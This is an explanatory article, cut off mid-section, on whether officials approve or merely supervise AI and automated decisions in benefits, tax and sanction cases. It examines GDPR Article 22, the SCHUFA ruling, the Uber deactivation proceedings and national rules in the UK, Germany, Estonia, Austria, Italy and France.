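# Human approval and human supervision of AI decisions in administrative and criminal-sanction cases

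## Approval and supervision: the two human roles

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, how much tax someone owes, who may hold a licence and whom to fine. Some courts also use it in criminal cases. The software may only score an application, or it may draft and send the whole decision. Most designers keep an official in the process, usually in one of two ways. In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement (approval), no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. In a *human-over-the-loop* arrangement (supervision), the system decides by default, and a person monitors it and can intervene.

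Lawyers care about the difference because administrative law developed around human officials. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in a programme covered in SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, observed that public law developed to hold these officials accountable, not automated systems. The Commission considers it still an open question whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a particular statutory function.

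### Decisions, penalties and criminal sanctions

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public body in an individual case. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative-law principles for the organisation's member states, lists building permission, public housing, tax matters and vehicle licensing as typical subjects. It excludes judicial decisions and public authorities' role in criminal investigations. Some administrative decisions follow mechanically from the facts, as when a benefit is due to anyone below a certain income. Others involve discretion, the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes.

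An administrative penalty is a punishment that a public body imposes without a criminal court, usually because someone broke an administrative rule. Fines are the usual form, but the body can also confiscate goods, close a business or suspend a permit. *Sanction (administrative)*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, defines an administrative sanction as an unfavourable act that the law attaches to an offence and that differs from civil and penal sanctions. A criminal sanction follows a conviction, including one by penal order, a procedure without a trial.

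If a licensing authority refuses to renew a taxi driver's licence because he no longer meets the eyesight standard, that is an ordinary administrative decision, even though it harms him. The Council of Europe explicitly says that refusing a licence for unmet requirements is not a sanction. If the authority suspends the licence because he overcharged passengers, it has probably imposed an administrative penalty. If a court convicts him of dangerous driving and sends him to prison, he has received a criminal sanction. These distinctions vary between countries. A Council of Europe study reports that differences in how member states use administrative and criminal sanctions have held up negotiations on several criminal-law conventions. The European Court of Human Rights also sometimes treats a penalty as criminal when national law calls it administrative.

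### How a score becomes a decision

A risk score or a draft letter normally binds nobody. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution be kept separate. In a benefits claim, for example, the software makes a prediction when it estimates from payroll data that a claimant earns too much, and a recommendation when it proposes a refusal and drafts the letter. There is a decision only when an official adopts the refusal on the office's behalf, or when the software does so without an official because the office has configured it that way. Execution comes last, when the payments stop.

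According to the Council of Europe, in most legal systems a decision that the authority has not properly notified is valid but has no legal effect on the person concerned. So there is usually an interval between the software finishing and the claimant's position changing. An official who steps in during that interval can prevent a wrong refusal from taking effect, rather than having to repair it later.

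The handbook calls a decision partially automated if an algorithm supports the procedure, and fully automated if the authority delegates the whole procedure to the algorithm. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* describes most current applications as primarily informing decisions, which suggests that support is still the more common use. But "support" is broad enough to cover both a caseworker who glances at a score among twenty documents and one who clicks "confirm" on a finished refusal.

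### Singapore's three arrangements

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) offered a tidier vocabulary in the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide written mainly for businesses. It has three categories:

- **Human-in-the-loop.** The person keeps full control and the AI supplies only recommendations or input. Nothing happens without an affirmative act by the person, such as a command to proceed. The PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and then makes the final diagnosis herself.
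- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The system executes decisions with no human oversight and no option of override. An online shop that recommends products automatically works this way.
- **Human-over-the-loop.** The person monitors or supervises, can take over when the model fails or meets something unexpected, and can adjust its parameters while it runs. Here the example is a driver who changes a satellite navigation route because of congestion.

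An *override* occurs when a person rejects or changes what the system proposed or decided. This can happen under approval, when the official declines to sign the draft or changes it, and under supervision, when she stops a decision that was about to be issued.

PDPC pairs these categories with a matrix of the probability and severity of harm to help organisations choose among them. The definitions are usable but have two weaknesses. The navigation example fits poorly, because the software offers several routes and the driver picks one, which looks more like approval than supervision. The definition of human-in-the-loop also combines two separate conditions, that the person must act before anything happens and that the person has full control and enough information to judge. An official who signs whatever appears on the screen meets only the first condition.

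### The gate and the switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish the two roles purely by what each one causes. A person is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without her contribution. They call this role a gate. A person is on the loop (their term for what the PDPC calls over the loop) if the process produces decisions by default without her, but she can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role a switch.

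In practice, an officer is approving a decision if it will not be issued unless she acts. If it will be issued even when she does nothing, she is at most supervising.

Whether the human's role is approval or supervision can depend on a small detail of the software. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published an older, widely used scale of automation in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. Level 6 is one step up in machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the difference is one of kind, because a suggestion that gets no response is rejected at level 5 and carried out at level 6. That seems right, and it matters a good deal in a public office, where a backlog leaves suggestions unanswered.

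The test applies to each process separately, not to a whole institution or computer system. A benefits office might let software grant claims by itself but send every proposed refusal to an officer. The officer then has an approval role for refusals, but no role in grants unless she is given the means to stop them. A judge who consults a reoffending score before sentencing also has an approval role, because the score cannot produce a sentence without her.

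The causal test describes structure, does not measure quality, and does not settle what counts as a "decision" in law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a lender acts on the score afterwards. Lawyers call a decision *solely automated* if it is reached without meaningful human involvement, meaning involvement by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the result. Meaningful involvement is a separate test, which an arrangement can fail even if it passes the causal one.

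### Three ways to supervise

Supervisors can intervene at different moments, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes.

In *synchronous* supervision, someone watches the system work and can step in before a particular decision takes effect. The two authors make clear that this does not depend on speed. If a decision waits for three days and a supervisor can still stop it on the third, the supervision is still synchronous.

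*Asynchronous* supervision takes place after decisions are made. The supervisor reads logs or audits a sample each week, then adjusts the system or has it retrained. These changes improve only later decisions. Administrative law offers a limited remedy, because an authority can often revisit an earlier decision. The Council of Europe holds that authorities should withdraw unlawful decisions, subject to interests that people have legitimately acquired by relying on them. But a claimant may already have missed a rent payment by the time the authority withdraws the decision.

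*Anticipatory* supervision means setting limits in advance. The office might bar the system from refusing any claim that mentions a disability, or from demanding repayment above a fixed sum. Nobody needs to be watching when the limit applies. All software has limits that someone chose beforehand. To distinguish supervision from ordinary design, Baum and Laux require that the limits concern a live process in a specific setting, and that people can inspect the results and revise the limits.

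Of these modes, only live supervision can change an individual decision before it takes effect. If a live supervisor intervenes in one of 1,000 claims, only that claim's outcome depends on her, as fully as it would if she were approving every claim.

### The words vary

None of this vocabulary has a fixed meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to separate origins in three fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, human responses also help to train the model. People from these fields therefore misunderstand each other.

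"Over the loop" is the term most likely to mislead. PDPC treats "over" and "on" as synonyms, but Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish a person on the loop, who monitors and intervenes in exceptions, from a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance and so may never see an individual case. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists "human in command" beside the other two. Singapore's later guide, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It describes four levels of involvement, from a human who approves every action to one who only observes. In *Humans in the Lead*, LOTI, London's local-government technology office, deliberately replaces "in the loop" with the phrase in its title.

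The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) applies "automated decision-making" to technology that assists a decision, so this term, too, leaves it unclear whether an official made the decision.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the loop metaphor does real damage because it lets an organisation suggest safety without describing what the human does, much as greenwashing suggests environmental care. They have a point, which is a reason to ask what happens under any such label when the human does nothing.

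### One thousand claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, its software prepares a decision on each, and 30 of the decisions are wrong. Suppose also that an officer needs five minutes to check a file and recognises every error in it. The last assumption is optimistic, given automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

| Design | If the officer does nothing | What she can prevent |
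|---|---|---|
| An officer signs each decision | Nothing issues | Any of the 30 errors, before it reaches a claimant |
| All decisions issue automatically; she examines 50 afterwards | All 1,000 issue | None of the 30; only similar errors in later batches |
| Decisions wait two days for a possible veto | All 1,000 issue on the third day | Any error she finds within the two days |

If the officer has to sign each claim, she can catch all 30 errors. Checking every file takes her about 83 hours, or eleven working days, while the claimants wait.

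If decisions are issued automatically and she checks a sample later, the work takes her about four hours. A random sample of 50 will contain one or two of the errors on average, with roughly a one in five chance of containing none. She can have the errors she finds corrected and, if they share a cause, search for similar ones and have the software changed. But all 30 claimants have already received a wrong decision, and most will keep it unless they complain. Baum and Laux would class this as after-the-event supervision. Under the PDPC's definitions, it is arguably closer to human-out-of-the-loop, since nobody can override a decision as it is issued.

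The veto period falls in between. In two working days of seven and a half hours, the officer can read 180 files. If she picks them at random, she will stop five or six of the errors, and the other 820 decisions will go out unread. She does better if the software puts doubtful cases at the top of her list, provided it identifies them well. The office must also hold the letters back until the two days are over. If it notifies claimants at once and lets the officer cancel within two days, she is repairing decisions that have already taken effect, not vetoing them.

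The officer might instead examine her 50 files before the batch leaves. Baum and Laux give decisions "released only after batch review" as an example of live supervision with a delay. But she is supervising only if the batch would leave without her. If it cannot leave until she releases it, she is by their own definition a gate for all 1,000 claims, including the 950 she never opened.

### The unread signature

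Suppose again that the officer must sign each claim but, under pressure to clear the batch, signs all 1,000 in an hour, which is under four seconds a file. The claimants receive the same letters that a fully automatic system would have sent, including the 30 wrong ones.

Her sign-off is still approval in form, because the decision could not have been issued without it, and the causal test requires nothing more. Baum and Laux say directly that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, "however routine". An auditor who confirms that every decision carries a signature therefore learns that someone could have stopped each one, but not whether anyone considered doing so.

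Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the work of someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene in it, but is not a necessary link in it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them and concludes that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. This is hard to dispute when an officer signs after four seconds, but it is less convincing as a general rule. An officer who reads each file and refuses to sign the bad ones reduces the risk to claimants at least as much as a colleague with a veto button, so refusing to call her an overseer seems to be a choice about words. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they worry that someone whose job is to keep the process moving will find it hard to stand back and judge it. Where the roles must coincide, they suggest a second, independent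 reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

A procedure can also look like approval when it is actually supervision. Some workflow software treats a task as approved once a deadline passes. If an office adds such a timer to its signature step, each decision takes effect unless an officer intervenes in time, even if the procedure manual still requires an officer to approve every claim.

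## Deciding whether a decision counts as automated

An officer who signs 1,000 decisions in an hour formally approves them, but the law may still treat them as automated. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. It has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after Brexit, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with more permissive provisions. Police and prosecutors follow separate data protection rules in criminal cases.

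The idea is much older than current AI. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1978 French statute, under which a court decision that involved assessing human behaviour could not be based only on automated processing.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The software need not be AI. Refusing a social benefit has legal effects, and by the same reasoning so does a tax assessment or a fine. As examples of "similarly significant" effects, the regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Most decisions that a public body would want to automate easily meet the requirement about effects, so disputes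 tend to be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

The article prohibits such decisions, although its wording, a "right not to be subject to" them, could mean that they are lawful until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, treated it as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice has since confirmed that reading. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also describes it as a prohibition. The difference matters because many people would not know to object. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

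### The exception for decisions authorised by law

An organisation may take a solely automated decision about a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, they have given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it.

Public bodies mostly depend on a law that permits the automated decision and sets out suitable measures to protect the people it affects. A benefits office needs such a law because it has no contract with the claimant, and her consent means little when the office controls money she needs for rent.

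Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention on request, a chance to express a point of view, and a chance to contest the decision. Levitina writes as if these protections covered every permitted automated decision. Rijo ties them to the contract and consent exceptions only, and the article's wording supports him. But the preamble recommends the same protections in every case, and the Court of Justice has interpreted the measures that an authorising law must contain as including them. A statute that let software refuse claims and gave claimants no way to reach an official would therefore be hard to defend.

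The rule is stricter for health, ethnicity and other especially sensitive data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest. An office that handles disability claims will face this restriction constantly.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The GDPR does not define "solely". The usual test comes from the Working Party's guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. As Levitina summarises them, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to alter the decision, and must consider more than one source of information. If staff routinely apply a profile to people but have no real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

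The prohibition does not cover decisions in which a person reviews what is in effect the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account in making the final decision. Such decisions are not solely automated, according to a passage of the guidelines that Zwenne (2022) quotes in his lectures on profiling. An officer may therefore start from the software's proposal, as long as she does not simply adopt it.

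Under this legal test, a decision can count as automated whether the office uses approval or supervision. A person who approves every decision may still do too little for the approval to count as human involvement. With supervision, the answer can differ from one claim to the next. If the supervisor opens a claim and properly considers it before the decision takes effect, there has been human involvement. Her unused power to stop the claims she never opens seems unlikely to count as involvement in each of them, and weekly audits and limits set in advance are even less likely to count. An office that chooses supervision should normally assume that most of its decisions are solely automated and find a law that authorises them.

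### When the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice greatly limited organisations' ability to avoid taking a solely automated decision by having one organisation calculate a score and another decide. The case, C-634/21, is known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it her score, an estimate of how likely she was to meet her payments. She asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

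The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 by having decided nothing, and the bank would often be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

The case concerned a private lender, but the reasoning readily applies to a benefits office that buys fraud scores from a contractor or receives them from the tax authority. If the office draws strongly on the scores, whoever produces them may also need an exception under Article 22. The position is less clear when one authority both calculates the score and decides the claim. The claimant then has a single body to hold responsible, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. But the Court gave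 "decision" a broad meaning, which does not require the scorer to be a separate company.

### An official who nearly always agrees

If an official follows a risk score in 98 of every 100 cases, that figure alone does not prove that the score determines the decisions, though it looks like strong evidence.

The more accurate the software is, the weaker an officer's agreement rate becomes as evidence of how carefully the officer reviews its decisions. In the earlier example, the software prepared 1,000 decisions and got 30 of them wrong. An officer who read every file and never made a mistake would agree with it 970 times, while one who approved everything unread would agree 1,000 times. If the software made only three errors, the careful officer would agree 997 times, and it would be almost impossible to tell the two officers apart by their agreement rates.

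How the official reaches her result is more informative. If she examines the payroll data and the claimant's letter and forms a view before looking at the score, she relies on it very little, even though she often agrees with it. If she starts with the score and departs from it only when something in the file is plainly inconsistent with it, the two legal tests can lead to different results. She has authority, reads other material and occasionally changes the outcome, so her involvement is arguably meaningful and the refusal is hers. But the score still determines the outcome in nearly every case, so under SCHUFA producing it may itself be an automated decision. An authority in this position would be unwise to rely on the official's presence alone.

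### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Two proceedings against the ride-hailing company Uber show how these questions are decided on evidence. Uber is not a public body, but a driver who loses access to its app loses income, much as a claimant does when an office suspends a benefit.

A useful court case on nominal human involvement concerns drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted the data behind the decisions, and their claim depended partly on whether those decisions were solely automated. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Uber answered that an "Operational Risk team" decided to end a driver's access.

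Uber claimed that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. In its judgment of 4 April 2023, which WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". There had been no personal contact with the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before finally deciding. It ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the personal data behind the deactivations.

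An authority could easily end up in the same position, with real reviewers, job titles and a written procedure, but unable to show that the reviewers do anything. Records of what reviewers examined, whom they contacted and which results they changed would have been much better evidence than a description of the team.

In the second proceeding, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed a far larger sanction, fining Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* sets out the authority's findings, which concern events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated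 and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the practice. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The French regulator, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch regulator on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator therefore did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do, and its decision is not a ruling against rubber-stamping. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the deactivation decisions first.

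Uber disputes some of the facts. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also says that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the appeal may produce a ruling on what its reviewers did.

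The finding on temporary deactivation is probably the most important one for public bodies. An office might let software suspend payments as soon as it detects possible fraud, and have an officer investigate afterwards. On the Dutch authority's reasoning, the suspension is a decision in its own right if it cuts off someone's income, and even a thorough investigation afterwards does not make it a human decision.

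### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would replace the article's individual right with a list of conditions under which an organisation may decide by automated means alone. It would also make clear that an organisation may do so even if a human could have taken the decision. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under these amendments.

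That may be true of a company that can rely on contracts. In the Commission's draft, the clause about a human alternative belongs to the contract exception, so it would help lenders and platforms more than benefits offices. A public body would still need a law that authorises its automated decisions. In August 2026 PPC Land described the legal text as unsettled, and in October Rijo still presented the original article as the rule in force, so designing a system around the proposal is risky.

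### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has already made a larger change. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new ones generally permit them if the organisation puts safeguards in place.

Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no threshold for how much profiling makes a decision solely automated.

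The same Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, a decision would not be entirely automated if an officer could have read the file but did not. Parliament chose a stricter test for ordinary public bodies, so an unused opportunity should not be enough to stop their decisions from counting as automated.

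Article 22B still restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision of this kind only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A council could therefore automate decisions on ordinary parking permits without special authorisation under these articles, but not on permits that depend on a medical condition. The articles also leave open the Law Commission's question of whether the statute behind a public function allows automation at all.

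Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about solely automated significant decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike Article 22(3) of the EU regulation, it makes no exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power either to count hurried sign-offs as meaningful involvement or to exclude them.

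### What the UK regulator expects

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. Another law firm, Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*).

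The central test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can genuinely affect the outcome before the organisation puts it into effect, and is competent, authorised and free to change it. Because of the timing requirement, an appeal officer with full power to reverse a refusal a month later provides a safeguard but does not take part in the original decision.

Wiggin's *Automated decision making* reports that the ICO's draft proposes an "expansive meaning" of "decision", which covers a conclusion or an outcome. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* gives the example closest to public administration, in which a social security system uses profiling to evaluate whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay her. The ICO treats this as a solely automated decision with a legal effect, and adds that the amount could affect her livelihood or her ability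 to rent a home.

The draft is harder to apply to systems that merely follow rules already set by a human. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* notes that these systems fall outside the draft's scope, and gives the example of accepting or declining payment cards by type. But many benefit rules, such as an income ceiling, are also fixed in advance. If software refuses everyone above the ceiling, a person wrote the rule but nobody took part in the individual refusal, and Article 22A is about the individual decision. A public body would be safer to provide the safeguards here too. Similarly, when a decision is significant for only some people, the ICO encourages organisations to protect everyone unless they can reliably tell who those people are.

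### Five questions for three cases

A designer or reviewer can put the test into a sequence and stop at the first answer that settles the matter.

1. Does the result have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person? If not, these rules do not apply.
2. Can someone change the result before it takes effect? If not, it is solely automated.
3. Does she have the authority, competence, information and time to change it? If not, it is solely automated.
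4. Does she actually consider the case, using more than the software's output? If not, it is solely automated.
5. Does a score nevertheless settle the result in nearly every case? If so, in the EU the score may itself be an automated decision.

| Question | Signed but unread refusal | Score that only orders a queue | Draft the officer rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant effect? | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
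| 2. Changeable in time? | Yes | – | Yes |
| 3. Authority, competence, information, time? | No, at four seconds a file | – | Yes |
| 4. Real consideration? | – | – | Yes |
| 5. Score settles it anyway? | – | – | No, if she tests it against the file |
| **Result** | Solely automated | Usually outside these rules | Not solely automated |

The unread refusal already fails the question about time. If the officer had a full hour for the file and still did not open it, the refusal would fail the fourth question instead. In the EU, the office therefore needs a law that authorises automated refusals. It may well lack one, because it believed that its officers were deciding. In the UK, the refusal may be permissible if it involves no sensitive data, but the office must still give the claimant the Article 22C safeguards. It has probably not done so, for the same reason.

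A score that only orders a queue of claims usually has little effect on anyone if officers read every claim within the week. But if officers never reach the end of the queue, a claimant whom the software places last for months may fall behind with her rent, and the ranking is then arguably a significant decision that no person took. The same is true if a high position triggers an automatic suspension. If unread claims are refused by default at the end of the week, those refusals are solely automated, however good the ranking is.

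A rewritten draft is the clearest case of human involvement, provided the officer has changed or tested its substance. Suppose the software proposes to refuse a claim because of undeclared income, and the officer finds from the payslips that the money was a single back payment. She grants the claim and writes new reasons, so the result depends on her judgment. If she only makes the letter politer and doesn't examine the refusal, she has edited the text without making a decision. A record of her changes would show many edits in both cases, so an auditor also needs to see what she checked.

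### What happens once a person is involved

The test has only two outcomes, and their legal consequences differ sharply. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that the Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. The EU's Article 22 has the same limit, except in cases that fall under SCHUFA.

Suppose the same faulty fraud score leads to the refusal of two people's claims. Software refuses the first claim on its own. An officer spends twenty minutes on the second and reads the file, but gives the score too much weight and also refuses. In the UK, Article 22C gives the first claimant a right to information about the automated decision and to human intervention. The second claimant has neither right under that article. She keeps her general data protection rights and any appeal that administrative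 law provides, but she may never learn that there was a score.

This also gives organisations a reason to classify their software as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making, and ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) observes that many do. The label will often be accurate. In central government alone, the public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including some that score Universal Credit claims for risk or select tax cases for investigation. People affected by these tools largely fall outside the special safeguards if officials properly consider the results.

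Careful human review is still worth having and should not be discouraged, but it does not replace information about the software or a check on whether its scores are reliable. Huq argues that English public law can supply part of what is missing, because officials already have a duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. He thinks that if they rely heavily on an AI recommendation, those inquiries should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable.

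## Choosing between approval and supervision for administrative decisions

Data protection law can determine whether a benefits office's refusals count as automated and whether the office needs a statute to authorise them, but it does not determine whether a human should approve or supervise them. For an ordinary decision, which grants or refuses something without punishing anyone, the office should look first at the statute behind the decision and at its country's law of administrative procedure. The EU AI Act also applies if the software is AI and the Act lists its use as high-risk. The office can choose by weighing the risks only where these rules leave it a choice.

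National laws use different criteria to determine the human role. In Germany it depends mainly on whether the decision involves discretion, in Canada on how much harm the decision could do, and in France partly on whether the software can change its own rules. An arrangement that is lawful in one country may therefore be unlawful in another.

### Germany: legal authority and no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, reproduced by Lexmea) lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

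An imaginary rule on fruit sellers in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) helps to distinguish discretion from a margin of assessment. An inspector first judges whether the fruit is rotten, a word the rule does not define. If it is, she can close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. Her choice of measure is discretion. Her judgment about the fruit would involve a margin of assessment only if the courts left the final decision on it to the authority. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term means, so a vague word in a statute does not by itself rule out automation.

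Under the first condition, an authority cannot automate decisions simply because they are mechanical. Germany's broadcasting fee rules provide an example of the permission it needs: Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to issue fee notices fully automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

If either condition fails, a person has to make the decision, which in practice means approval. A veto period would probably not be enough, because any decision that nobody opened during it would be fully automatic under section 35a.

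In Germany, social benefits and taxes have their own procedural codes, so section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to them. Student grants fall under the Social Code, and section 31a of its tenth book permits full automation as long as nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. Unlike section 35a, it does not mention discretion.

German authorities must also consider relevant facts that a person submits and the automatic process would miss. Ferrari Zumbini's comparative study of administrative law, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, treats this duty as a way of bringing a human element back in. For example, if a student writes in a comment box that her father died last month, the office cannot ignore her comment just because the software reads only numbers.

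### Criteria that a computer can check

Estonia automates far more than Germany, but it too has left discretion to humans. According to Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, machines there have mostly handled less important tasks, and they do not exercise discretionary powers even in more important ones. In practice, a decision can be automated only if a computer can check the criteria, usually against state registers. Estonia's X-Road system connects the public databases, so software can look up a date of birth or a recorded income, and it logs every access. Ferrari Zumbini reports that a human must intervene if the algorithm cannot protect values such as privacy, security or fairness.

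A draft Estonian amendment would have let rule-based software make discretionary decisions by following internal guidelines that listed the permissible alternatives. According to Covilla, the draft was shelved for political reasons. A reform of the general procedure law was still under way in 2026. For now, an Estonian authority has to look for permission in the statute for its own field.

Article 44 of Catalonia's general procedure law similarly limits automated action to acts that can be programmed based on objective criteria and parameters (quoted in Ponce Solé, *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*).

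This test sometimes gives a different result from the German one. Suppose a grant is higher for students who live away from their parents. The official has no discretion, since a student either lives away or doesn't. But the population register may be out of date, and then no computer can check the condition reliably. An office that considered only discretion would automate this decision and get some cases wrong.

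### Austria's approval rule and the bill to relax it

Austria's general rule is the strictest of those considered here. Under section 18(3) of its General Administrative Procedure Act, a human must approve each decision. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a draft law of March 2026, acknowledge that fully automated systems cannot meet this requirement, because it calls for an official act of will in each individual case.

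The approval rule guarantees that a person signs off on the decision, but little else. Ferrari Zumbini calls the human signature "merely formal", although it identifies a responsible person. Federal tax law does not require even the signature, since it treats automated decisions as approved if the authority's own IT system generated them.

The government's bill of June 2026 would add a section 18a on fully automated written decisions. In the version published by the Austrian Parliament, the section would apply unless the rules for a particular field provide otherwise, which would reverse the current default. The digital rights group epicenter.works objects in its *Beilage Offener Brief* that a superior authority would choose the fields for automation by regulation. This objection is serious because the legislature would then never have to decide which claimants lose their human decision-maker.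 In September the group sent an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), to members of the constitutional committee before their autumn debate on the bill. Anyone designing a system in Austria should check the bill's current status.

### Italy: from a human contribution to a human decision

Italy's rule began in the courts. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent far from home without an explanation they could understand, and they sued.

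In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted the use of algorithms but required that their rules be knowable and open to full judicial review. It also held that software must have no discretion, so officials have to make their choices beforehand, when they write the rules.

In judgment 8472 of the same year, the court saw no reason of principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions, but it set conditions. One was the principle of non-exclusivity, which requires the process to include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automatic decision. Judgment 881 of 2020 repeated this principle. In a passage that Ponce Solé quotes, the court added that algorithms are especially useful for standardised procedures with many applications, objectively verifiable data and no discretion.

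The judgments do not make clear whether non-exclusivity requires approval. The word "validating" suggests that it does, and the court referred to the human-in-the-loop model. But a supervisor with real power to stop a decision can also refute it. On a cautious reading, a person should at least approve refusals.

Law 132 of 2025 is stricter, but only for AI. Under Article 14, public authorities may use AI to support their decisions, but a person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the result. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a system that issues decisions by default. However, the law uses the EU's definition of AI, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The case law probably still governs such software, so an Italian authority may have more freedom to automate decisions with rule-based software than with AI.

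### France and algorithms that change their own rules

France expressly permits some fully automated administrative decisions, under conditions now in Article 47 of its 1978 data protection act. The software may not use sensitive data. The authority must tell the person affected that an algorithm made the decision, and must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to them in detail how it worked in their case. Software alone may not decide an administrative appeal.

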